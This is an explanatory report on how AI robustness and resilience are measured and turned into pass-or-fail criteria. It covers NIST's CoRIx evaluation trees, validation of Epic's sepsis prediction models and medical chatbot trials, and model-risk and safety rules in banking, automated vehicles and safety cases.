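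The root of the pilot tree is labelled "valid and reliable", the AI RMF characteristic that includes robustness. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, a presentation on the planned design, said the index would cover all seven trustworthiness characteristics and would be "not a single real-valued score". The pilot, however, covers only one characteristic and has a single number at the top. It has no branch for resilience. Red teaming tests whether guardrails withstand attack, but nothing in the tree measures how quickly an application detects a fault, reaches a safe state or recovers.

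Another weakness is that NIST chose the pilot's items after testing, in a step it calls a "crosswalk", which matches questions to the quality being measured. Analysts who choose items at that stage have to work with questions written for other purposes, and they could favour items that give a convenient result, even unintentionally. There is no sign that NIST's analysts did so, but readers cannot rule it out because the list was not fixed beforehand. The tree uses five of the 13 rating questions for field testers. It leaves out "I can rely on the application", although reliability is half of the label at the root. There may be good reasons for this, since people can rely on a poor tool, but a crosswalk written before the test would have recorded them.

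Annotators and users also sometimes disagreed. Annotators gave the meal planner 6.30 in model testing, while field testers gave it 2.03. If both groups were measuring the same quality, at least one measured it badly. If they were measuring different qualities, it is unclear what their combined scores represent.

Finally, the proxy scenarios are safe to run with volunteers, but nobody yet knows whether refusing to reveal the end of a sitcom predicts refusing to reveal a patient's records. An evaluator would have to test the same applications on both kinds of secret to find out. Greenberg and colleagues list formal validation of CoRIx as future work.

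### The case for trees, and when one number helps

Greenberg and colleagues defend the tree more than the number at its root. A tree keeps the steps that a conventional benchmark score leaves out and shows which rule produced each result. Experts can build their knowledge into its structure, and one tree can combine evidence as different as user surveys, security tests and energy use. A tree can also hold anything that a single score can, because an ordinary accuracy figure is a tree with two levels. The TV Spoilers headline number could be recalculated only because NIST published the branches.

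A tree also makes it harder to rank systems that have no clear order. Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same shape and rules have a partial ordering, provided every rule gives results that can be ordered. One tree ranks below another only if its value is no higher at every point:

M ≤ N if and only if M(k) ≤ N(k) for every group k

Of the three invented X-ray tools compared earlier, Tool A found the largest share of collapsed lungs in every row, so its tree of miss rates would rank below the other two. Tool B was better than Tool C for patients over 80 but worse on portable machines, so neither of their trees ranks below the other. A hospital choosing between them has to decide which patients matter more for its purposes, a decision that a single average would have made implicitly.

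Greenberg and colleagues also suggest that trees may reduce gaming and the risk that a model has seen the test questions in training. The claim about gaming is plausible, because a tree shows when a developer has improved one branch at the expense of another. But reducing the risk of exposure in training depends on keeping the questions secret, which a tree doesn't do. NIST printed all 16 of its prompts in the report, so future models may train on them.

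NIST plans to address many of the pilot's weaknesses by carrying uncertainty through the tree, testing robustness in a wider range of contexts, exploring weights for the items, and doing the crosswalk while it writes the questions. Greenberg and colleagues are considering bootstrapping, redrawing the sample many times and recalculating the score each time to see how much it varies. For now, they think trees are better suited to describing one system than to comparing several.

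A single score is most useful for following one system over time. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent scores 2.4 before an update and 3.6 after it (invented figures), with the same tasks, questions and rules. If repeated evaluations of an unchanged agent usually differ by no more than 0.3, the rise justifies checking the lower levels of the tree for the cause. But the score is a poor basis for approving or rejecting the agent, because nothing links it to an amount of harm. Greenberg and colleagues describe both 4.29 and 6.30 as signs of moderate risk and give no boundaries between low, moderate and high. According to NIST's overview, ARIA is not designed for oversight or certification.

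In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who leads the NIST division responsible for the work, says a single performance number is "often insufficient". The article also reports that future versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own risk tolerances. That would make the scores more relevant to each user, but organisations with different settings could no longer compare results.

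The hospital can use a tree for approval if it changes the rule at the root. Each condition gets its own branch with a sensitivity, a confidence bound and a threshold, and the root passes only if every branch passes. In the release test, this rule would have produced a fail and traced it to portable machines, even though the average passed. If the hospital also wants a numerical summary, it should set the items and rules before testing and recalculate the result under a few reasonable alternatives, as in the table of headlines above. If the conclusion changes depending on whether the hospital uses the median or the mean, it is too weak to act on.

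### NIST's tools from 2026

NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* on 18 September 2026, six weeks after the draft of the TEVV-Athlon method. The manual outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application. NIST had run ARIA itself, and the manual is a step towards other organisations planning such evaluations for their own applications.

NIST's other new project, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), is a platform where developers submit models for testing on data that is kept secret from them. Organisations with suitable data can supply a dataset and a task. In its July 2026 road map, NIST (2026) said the platform was launching with three tests and results from one model, and that it hoped to reach hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. The first three tests involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the evaluation period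 was due to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

Each result will include the model, dataset, task and metric, along with a measure of uncertainty, which the CoRIx headlines lack. However, AITE has a narrower scope because it tests models on fixed data, without red teamers or ordinary users. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

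In principle, the hospital could supply a set of X-rays and let NIST compare several vendors' models on them without any vendor seeing the images. But the vendors would have to volunteer, and NIST is accepting very few new tests in the first phase. Even then, the comparison would cover only the models, so the hospital would still have to test the rest of the system.

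## Health care: the requirements and what testing found

Medical researchers do not agree on what makes a model robust. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 studies of models that help with diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, and found eight meanings of robustness. Some studies covered several models, types of data or meanings, so the review counts 526 combinations of these.

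| Robust to what? | Example | Who can usually test it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Noise, blur or rotation in an image | Vendor or hospital |
| Missing data | A blood test that nobody ordered | Vendor or hospital |
| New data and settings | Another hospital, scanner or age group | Vendor or hospital |
| Deliberate attacks | An image that someone changed to fool the model | Vendor, or a tester with access |
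| Uncertain labels | Experts who disagree about the training images | Vendor |
| Unbalanced data | Few deaths among many survivors in the training data | Vendor |
| Choice of features | Measurements that vary with image contrast | Vendor |
| Choice of model and training | Different training settings | Vendor |

The last four meanings mostly concern how the vendor built the model. A vendor could truthfully call the X-ray tool robust because it reaches the same accuracy under different training settings, but the hospital still wouldn't know how well it works with portable machines. Buyers should therefore ask what the tool is robust to.

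Researchers study some of these meanings far more than others. Altered inputs made up 27% of the combinations and unbalanced data only 3%. Studies considered deliberate attacks only for deep learning models, which are many-layered neural networks, and only one study tried them on doctors' notes. Missing data made up 20% of the combinations that used clinical records, although such records often have gaps.

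The review shows little about resilience. Balendran and colleagues searched for "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and acknowledge that searching for "resilience" might have found different studies. None of their eight categories covers detecting a fault or recovering from it. They also ran the main search in March 2023, before most medical work on large general-purpose models. A further search in October 2024 found only two eligible studies of such models.

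*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline for trustworthy AI in health care, divides the subject differently again. Its robustness principle covers variations in the input data, "universality" covers performance at new sites, and "fairness" covers performance across groups of patients. NIST, by contrast, uses "generalizability" as another name for robustness. Of the X-ray hospital's six conditions, portable machines and the older detector would count as robustness, the outside hospital as universality, and patients over 80 as fairness. A team that read only the guideline's robustness chapter could miss the last two. The guideline has no separate principle for resilience, which it groups with robustness, reliability, safety and security.

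### What the main documents make measurable

FUTURE-AI has 30 recommendations, three of them on robustness. Under these three, developers should list the sources of variation at the design stage, train on representative data, and evaluate the tool under conditions that reflect clinical practice. Those conditions cover differences in machines and calibration, in imaging protocols, and in operators' experience and fatigue, as well as the poorer data that emergency units collect when they are busy. The X-ray hospital's six conditions didn't include the last of these, and it could add images from its busiest hours as a seventh.

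The guideline also recommends local validation, which means testing the tool with the patients, equipment and workflow of the site that will use it. If the tool performs worse there, the developers should recalibrate and retest it. But no recommendation specifies how much worse is acceptable.

The consensus process helps explain this. The guideline went through eight rounds of feedback and ended with 117 experts from 50 countries. After an early survey, the organisers discarded recommendations that drew considerable criticism, particularly those that prescribed specific methods. In the final vote, every recommendation had less than 5% disagreement. The general wording partly explains this near-unanimity, because experts can agree much more easily that a hospital should test a tool than that the tool's sensitivity must exceed 0.85. The experts also rejected a proposal that third parties should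 carry out clinical evaluations as impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited.

In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published joint guidance in September 2025. It calls for policies on local validation, monitoring and use, according to 24x7, a trade magazine on medical equipment. In June 2026, CHAI released playbooks on governance, and the Joint Commission launched a certification for hospitals and health systems, as reported in Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certification is voluntary, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

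The certificate applies to the organisation. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the programme does not evaluate or certify individual AI products, so a certified hospital could still be using a poor model. But the programme may prevent some failures, because a hospital that validates models locally has a good chance of discovering that a model works badly on its patients.

The FDA deals with individual devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, legally nonbinding guidance on how a manufacturer can get planned changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them, according to Knobbe Martens, another law firm. The X-ray vendor could use such a plan to retrain its tool on more images of patients lying down. The manufacturer proposes the test, so the hospital should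 ask to see it and check whether portable machines have their own threshold.

FDA's broader guidance on the whole life of an AI device is still a draft. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the 67-page document, which covers risks, data and user interfaces and gives examples of the documentation to submit. FDA has since put the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance, which has lower priority than the A-list. In September 2025, the agency also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but this request creates no requirement.

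| Document | Metric and conditions | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE-AI | Detailed examples of conditions; the team chooses the robustness metric | None | Voluntary guideline, published 2025 |
| Joint Commission certification | Assesses the hospital's governance and monitoring | None for individual products | Voluntary, launched June 2026 |
| FDA guidance on change plans | The manufacturer describes each change and its assessment | The manufacturer proposes it | Final since August 2025, not binding |
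| FDA guidance on the device life cycle | Advice on what to manage and document | Left to the submission | Draft of January 2025 |

A hospital that follows all four will have better conditions and better records, but it still has to choose its own pass mark.

### The first Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a hospital prediction model involved sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Delayed treatment increases the risk of death. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

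Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Researchers at Michigan Medicine measured an AUROC of 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

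Of every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in about 181, but only 22 of those patients had sepsis, and it missed the other 44 cases. Its sensitivity was therefore 33%, and staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Some of the correct alerts were of little use because doctors had already begun treatment. Only about five of the 22 patients the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time.

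Epic had calculated its figures correctly, but Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that it had defined sepsis differently from his team. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, so it could do well on Epic's test by detecting that they already suspected it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had acted.

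This is a failure of construct validity, and a higher AUROC threshold would not have corrected it. A hospital could have caught it with a criterion like this one, whose figures are invented: "In a test on our own patients, the model flags more than 50% of sepsis cases before staff order antibiotics, with 95% confidence, and at least one alert in five is correct. Otherwise, we keep the alerts off." The first model fails both parts. The words "before staff order antibiotics" matter most because they exclude alerts that tell doctors what they already know.

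### Evidence since 2021

Later studies confirmed that the Michigan result was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent tests of several Epic models. The table shows AUROC.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Independent average | Range across tests |
|---|---|---|---|
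| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figure for deterioration was almost exactly right on average, but its figures for end-of-life care and missed appointments were far too high for the sites that tested them. A buyer with only the vendor's figures could not have known which were accurate. Some of the lowest results came from unusual groups, such as patients receiving antibiotics at home, so the ranges partly reflect use outside the usual population.

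The averages are also a poor guide for any one hospital. For the sepsis model, Patel and colleagues attribute 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. Scores within one network of nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. At the lowest-scoring hospital, the model was barely better than guessing, so a good result from another hospital in the network would have been misleading.

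In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train further on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using data from live operation. It did better than the first version at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set the cut-off at each one so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

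| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row is calculated from the row above it. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a complete blood count, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. That is reasonable for measuring how well the model predicts, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its patients the model will help should count them, because they are ill even if their blood count isn't ready. Counting them lowers the share of cases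 the model would find at Michigan from 60% to 42%. Missing data is one of the eight meanings of robustness, and a criterion that included "no blood count yet" as a condition would have revealed this gap.

The cut-offs differ just as much. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to find 60% of its cases, so it would have found fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37. A vendor's standard setting therefore cannot replace a local test.

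AUROC alone would also misrepresent the workload. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon or Emory because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Michigan would pass a criterion of "AUROC above 0.80" but fail the requirement that at least one alert in five be correct, because 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

Results also depend on whether the tester counts patients or scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers count patients. In the four-site study, a patient counted as flagged if any score before sepsis began reached the cut-off. But patients who stay longer get more scores, which creates more chances of a false alarm. The median was 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. When the researchers instead tested whether each score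 predicted sepsis within four hours, Michigan's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75. A doctor who has to respond to an alert needs the score-level result, while a team that keeps a daily watch list can use the patient-level result.

Doctors in the study could see the alerts, which may have led them to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would have made the model look better, but sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so a large effect of this kind is less likely. The results also don't apply to a hospital that doesn't train the model on its own records, because every site in the study had done so.

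In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of the model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second. A hospital that had agreed beforehand to turn off the alerts if the model failed a test would have had a clear reason to act on the evidence.

### A silent test, step by step

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) followed a reporting guideline for prediction models. Most of the study's steps also match subcategories of the AI RMF, so it shows how the framework's general outcomes could look in a clinical test.

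1. **Scope (MAP 3.3).** The researchers included adults at nine hospitals: two academic centres, five community hospitals and two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. They left out some groups, such as patients admitted directly to psychiatric care.
2. **Local training.** They matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. The test used later encounters, so none appeared in both sets.
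3. **Realistic conditions (MEASURE 2.3).** From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient in the hospitals every 15 minutes. The software stored the scores without showing them to staff, so the alerts could not change anyone's treatment.
4. **The right answer.** The researchers identified sepsis by three standard definitions and checked their database searches against 35 patient records.
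5. **Size and cut-offs.** They calculated the minimum sample size and chose rules for the cut-offs in advance. One rule required the model to find at least 80% of cases, and another required at least 15% of alerts to be correct.
6. **Limits of generalizability (MEASURE 2.5).** They reported results by type of hospital, patient group and ward, and looked for changes from week to week.

The three definitions gave different answers for the same patients and the same scores:

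| Definition | Main use | Cases among 198,494 encounters | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The last column summarises how often alerts are correct across all cut-offs. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model performed best for Sepsis-3, the definition they had trained it on. But by AUROC it did best for SEP-1. The precision measure favours common conditions, because random guessing scores the same as the share of patients who have the condition. Compared with that score, the model did about 13 times better for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event. A vendor could therefore choose a definition and a metric that suit its product, so the criterion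 has to name both.

AUROC for predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours also varied by location, from 0.90 in emergency departments to 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the overall AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. So part of the model's apparent accuracy again came from scores produced after a doctor suspected sepsis, though it kept more of its accuracy than the first version had at Michigan.

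At the cut-off that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model found 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each case found. The first version required about eight assessments per case at Michigan but found only a third of the cases. The definitions and patients differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that hospitals could find many more cases with similar work per case.

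The cut-off rules determine when the model raises an alert, but not whether the health system should use the model. Under MAP 1.5, the health system sets a risk tolerance for that decision, such as the largest acceptable number of false alerts per nurse per shift. If that number were set before the test, the results above would settle whether to use the model rather than only describe how it performed.

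### When people use a chatbot

A language model can do well on tests of its medical advice without helping the people who use it. Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study with 1,298 members of the public, who each considered medical scenarios from a set of ten. Some used one of three language models, while a control group did not. The models performed strongly on their own, but the people who used them were no better than the control group at deciding what kind of care to seek and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions, according to a later revision of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024).

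The researchers traced the problem to the conversation, in which users and models exchanged incomplete information and users had difficulty applying the models' suggestions. In an invented example, a model names the right condition 95% of the time when it has all the facts, but only 60% of users provide them and only 70% recognise the right suggestion among several. If success requires all three, users get the right answer 40% of the time. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would raise this only to 42%, while asking better questions and getting the facts from 90% of users would raise it to 60%.

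The study used simulated decisions, so it doesn't show what people would do when they were really ill. Its results show how a wide range of people handled ten medical problems, but they are weaker evidence about other problems. Current models may also be better at asking for missing facts, but a developer can show this only by repeating the trial with its current model.

Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

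A criterion that measures the person's decision would have caught this failure. For example, a hospital that wants to offer patients a chatbot could require that "users choose the right level of care more often than people who use the hospital's current advice page". If 40% of people choose correctly now and the chatbot raises this to 50% (invented figures), a trial needs about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the chatbot raises it to 60%, about 75 people in each group give the same chance. Few hospitals can recruit 600 people, but a vendor with customers across the country can, and a buyer can ask for the results.

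A stress test of a medical benchmark is much cheaper, but it checks only whether the model uses the evidence it is supposed to use. The tester removes the image or the decisive laboratory value from each question, or changes the order of the possible answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option image questions right, and still gets 60% right without the images (invented figures). Guessing would give 25%, so most of its success comes from clues in the text or from questions it saw in training. The hospital testing the X-ray tool can similarly cover the lungs in its test images. If the tool still flags the same patients, it is responding to something else, such as a chest tube.

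A model that passes such a test may still work poorly for its users, because removing an image doesn't show whether patients describe their symptoms well. The stress test is useful for rejecting a model before anyone pays for a trial with users.

### What a small hospital can afford to test

Small hospitals have fewer staff to run tests and fewer cases to test on. Suppose a hospital requires a sepsis model to find more than 50% of cases, with 95% confidence. If the model's true sensitivity is 60%, the sample-size formula used for the X-ray tool gives 153 cases for an 80% chance of passing. The study at Mass General Brigham shows how long it would take to collect them. Each of its two academic centres had an average of about ten Sepsis-3 cases a day, so one of them would need 15 days. For one of the critical access hospitals, the time depends on the definition:

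| Definition | Cases at both small hospitals in 168 days | Time for one of them to reach 153 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 102 | 17 months |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 31 | 4.5 years |
| SEP-1 | 19 | 7.4 years |

A full approval test is therefore slow under the broadest definition and impractical under the others. Rejecting a bad model takes much less time. The hospital could run the model silently until it has seen 30 Sepsis-3 cases, which would take about 14 weeks, and reject it if it flags 12 or fewer of them. A model with a sensitivity of 33%, like the first Epic model at Michigan, has an 84% chance of failing, while one with a sensitivity of 60% has a 2% chance. Passing doesn't prove that the model is good, but this rule would probably have kept the first version's alerts off the wards.

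Alert burden is even easier to measure, because the hospital doesn't need to know who had sepsis. Each small hospital in the study had about 33 encounters a day. After two weeks, a hospital that size could estimate an alert rate of 18% to within about 3.5 percentage points. That rate means about six alerts a day, and the hospital could ask its nurses whether they could handle that many.

For the rest, a small hospital has to rely on evidence from elsewhere, and some results transfer better than others. In the Massachusetts study, AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 at the critical access hospitals and 0.88 at the academic centres, so the model ranked patients about equally well in both groups. But the precision measure was 0.12 at the critical access hospitals and 0.25 at the academic centres, because sepsis was much rarer at the critical access hospitals. A small hospital that relied on the academic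 centres' figures would greatly overestimate the share of its alerts that were correct.

Several small hospitals with the same model could also pool their cases for the approval test, while each runs its own 30-case check and counts its own alerts. Each hospital needs the vendor's cooperation to store scores without showing them, so the contract should allow a silent period of at least 14 weeks. It should also let the hospital withdraw if the model fails.

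## Banking, vehicles, aviation and critical infrastructure

Banks, carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and grid operators had rules for judging models and machines long before NIST published the AI RMF. The comparison below of how far each sector has turned robustness and resilience into pass-or-fail tests covers whether there is a defined operating scope, a metric and a threshold, and who checks the results.

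### Banking guidance on model risk

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, spot fraud and estimate trading losses. Model risk is the danger that such a model costs the bank money because it is wrong or because staff misuse it. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They expected banks to examine a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its forecasts with what happened. They also wanted "effective challenge" from experts independent of the developers who had enough standing to get faults fixed.

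On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three checks and effective challenge. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) notes that the 2011 text had no method for ranking models by risk, while the agencies now want a bank's effort to match each model's complexity, materiality and extent of use.

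The new guidance covers scope fairly well. Developers should start from a clear statement of purpose, and a bank that extends a model to a new use should consider analysing that use separately. The agencies suggest out-of-time testing, which checks robustness to changing conditions by testing a model on data from a different period than the one it was built on, but they name no metric. The bank sets its own "established performance thresholds", and if results stay outside them, adjusting or rebuilding the model "may be warranted". By comparison, the hospital's criterion for its X-ray tool has a number and a fixed consequence.

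The bank's own validators or outside experts do the checking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, states that failing to comply with the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk results in unsafe practices or a breach of the law, but they cannot fault a bank for missing a standard in the guidance, because it contains none.

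The agencies also left out generative AI and agents, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", and said they would soon ask for information about how banks use them. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to work out for themselves how to handle agents. The exclusion is understandable, since comparing forecasts with outcomes is a poor way to test a chatbot that makes no forecasts. But it means that the oldest part of US banking practice on models does not cover generative AI or agents.

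### A banking test with a pass mark

Banking has had a numerical test for models since 1996. It covers forecasts of value at risk, the loss that a bank's trading should exceed on only one day in 100. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, told supervisors to count the "exceptions", the days in the past 250 on which the loss was larger than forecast. Up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone, five to nine in yellow and ten or more in red. Each exception from the fifth to the tenth raises the capital that the bank must hold against trading losses.

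An accurate model has 2.5 exceptions a year on average. If the days are independent, the chance of each result is as follows:

| How often losses really exceed the forecast | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 100 (accurate) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2 days in 100 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3 days in 100 | 13% | 65% | 22% |

The test almost never puts a good model in the red zone, but it often misses a model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions. The yellow zone partly makes up for this, because the bank's penalty increases with the strength of the evidence against its model. The hospital could likewise give a doubtful result a mild consequence, such as extra review of images, instead of forcing every result into pass or fail.

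Exceptions cluster in a crisis, so the assumption that days are independent fails when it matters most. The problem is worse for credit models. Even if a bank has a million loans, all the loans from one recession provide little more than a single test of whether its model holds up in a recession.

### The financial services framework

The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework adapts NIST's AI RMF to the needs of finance, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*. The Treasury released the framework on 19 February 2026. More than 100 financial institutions worked on it, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes it.

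The Cyber Risk Institute's FS AI RMF keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds 230 "control objectives", 59 of them under *measure*, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), written by contributors to the framework. Each objective has five example controls and four examples of evidence. The framework's references include SR 11-7, which the regulators replaced two months after the Treasury released the framework.

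It sets the scope for the whole institution rather than for each AI system. A bank answers a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption, and the number of objectives rises with the stage, from 21 to 126, 193 and 230. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) works through an imaginary bank that has a customer chatbot and gives its staff ChatGPT. The bank could reasonably place itself in the second or third stage, a difference of 67 objectives. Because it assesses itself, it can choose the lower stage and have less work to do. FTI Consulting advises choosing the higher stage, because a single employee who pastes in customer data may create more risk than the bank has planned for.

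As worded, the objectives are failed when an organisation doesn't do what they require. GV-1.1.1, for example, begins, "The organization identifies, monitors, and integrates applicable laws, regulations, contractual obligations". The ten objectives that the law firm Taft summarises in Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) all require the organisation to do something, such as document, monitor or establish a process. None states what an AI system must achieve.

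In the example from FTI Consulting, the objectives closest to robustness and resilience are MS-2.4.1, which covers tracking a system's performance in use, and MG-4.1.6, which covers the bank's response to incidents. If they follow the same pattern, a bank with no monitoring fails MS-2.4.1, but a bank that carefully records its fraud model's decline meets it. A bank could also meet MG-4.1.6 with a procedure that takes three days to restore a service that customers need within the hour. NIST's MEASURE 2.7 has the same gap because it covers only evaluation and documentation.

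*Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, by another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, takes the opposite view, arguing that the objectives "are not abstract principles", because many correspond to specific system behaviours and to evidence that should withstand an audit. An auditor can check whether a monitoring report exists and who signed it, which is more than the AI RMF offers, but the report can exist whatever it shows about the model. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) adds that the framework is not binding and that its example controls and evidence are not guaranteed to satisfy a regulator or an auditor.

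A bank can close the gap by setting a required result for each objective. For MS-2.4.1, it could write, "Each month, the model flags more than 80% of card fraud by value, counted 60 days after the month ends, or the bank returns to its fixed rules" (invented figures). For resilience, American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* asks whether boards that feel confident about working without an AI system have tested their ability to do so under realistic conditions. A bank could run such a test by switching off the model's flags, as in the hospital's drill.

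British regulators already require something close to this for banking services. A bank must set its own "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption the service can bear, usually expressed as a length of time. Since 31 March 2025, the bank must also be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios.

### Vehicles: a requirement that one test run can fail

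An automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself, such as types of road, weather, time of day and traffic. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the term in its standard J3016. Hospital staff can enforce their system's operating scope by deciding which images to send, but a vehicle can leave its domain in the middle of a journey, for example when fog comes down, so it has to detect the change and respond.

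UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and brakes for itself on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between directions of traffic. One of its requirements concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other vehicle enters the lane, is greater than:

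T = v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 is a delay in seconds before braking takes full effect. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other vehicle at 30 km/h, v is 8.33 m/s and T is 8.33/12 + 0.35, or 1.04 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 8.7 metres. If a tester sets up this manoeuvre with a gap of 9 metres and the cars touch, the system has failed.

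The regulation is just as specific about graceful degradation. When the system reaches the limits of its domain, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt, and normally slows at no more than 4 m/s² until it stops. In countries that apply the regulation, an approval authority must approve the system before the manufacturer can sell it. The United States does not apply it, and manufacturers there self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards.

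All four questions therefore have clear answers, but only for the situations the regulation's drafters described. A car could pass the cut-in test at every speed and still respond wrongly to a mattress in the road.

### Safety cases

Engineers deal with situations that nobody listed by building a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires one. Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus (the figures are invented). Its main claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe for pedestrians on that route. The claim depends on narrower ones:

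- The shuttle detects pedestrians at least 30 metres away, in daylight and in rain.
- It can stop within 12 metres.
- It stops operating when rain is too heavy for its sensors.

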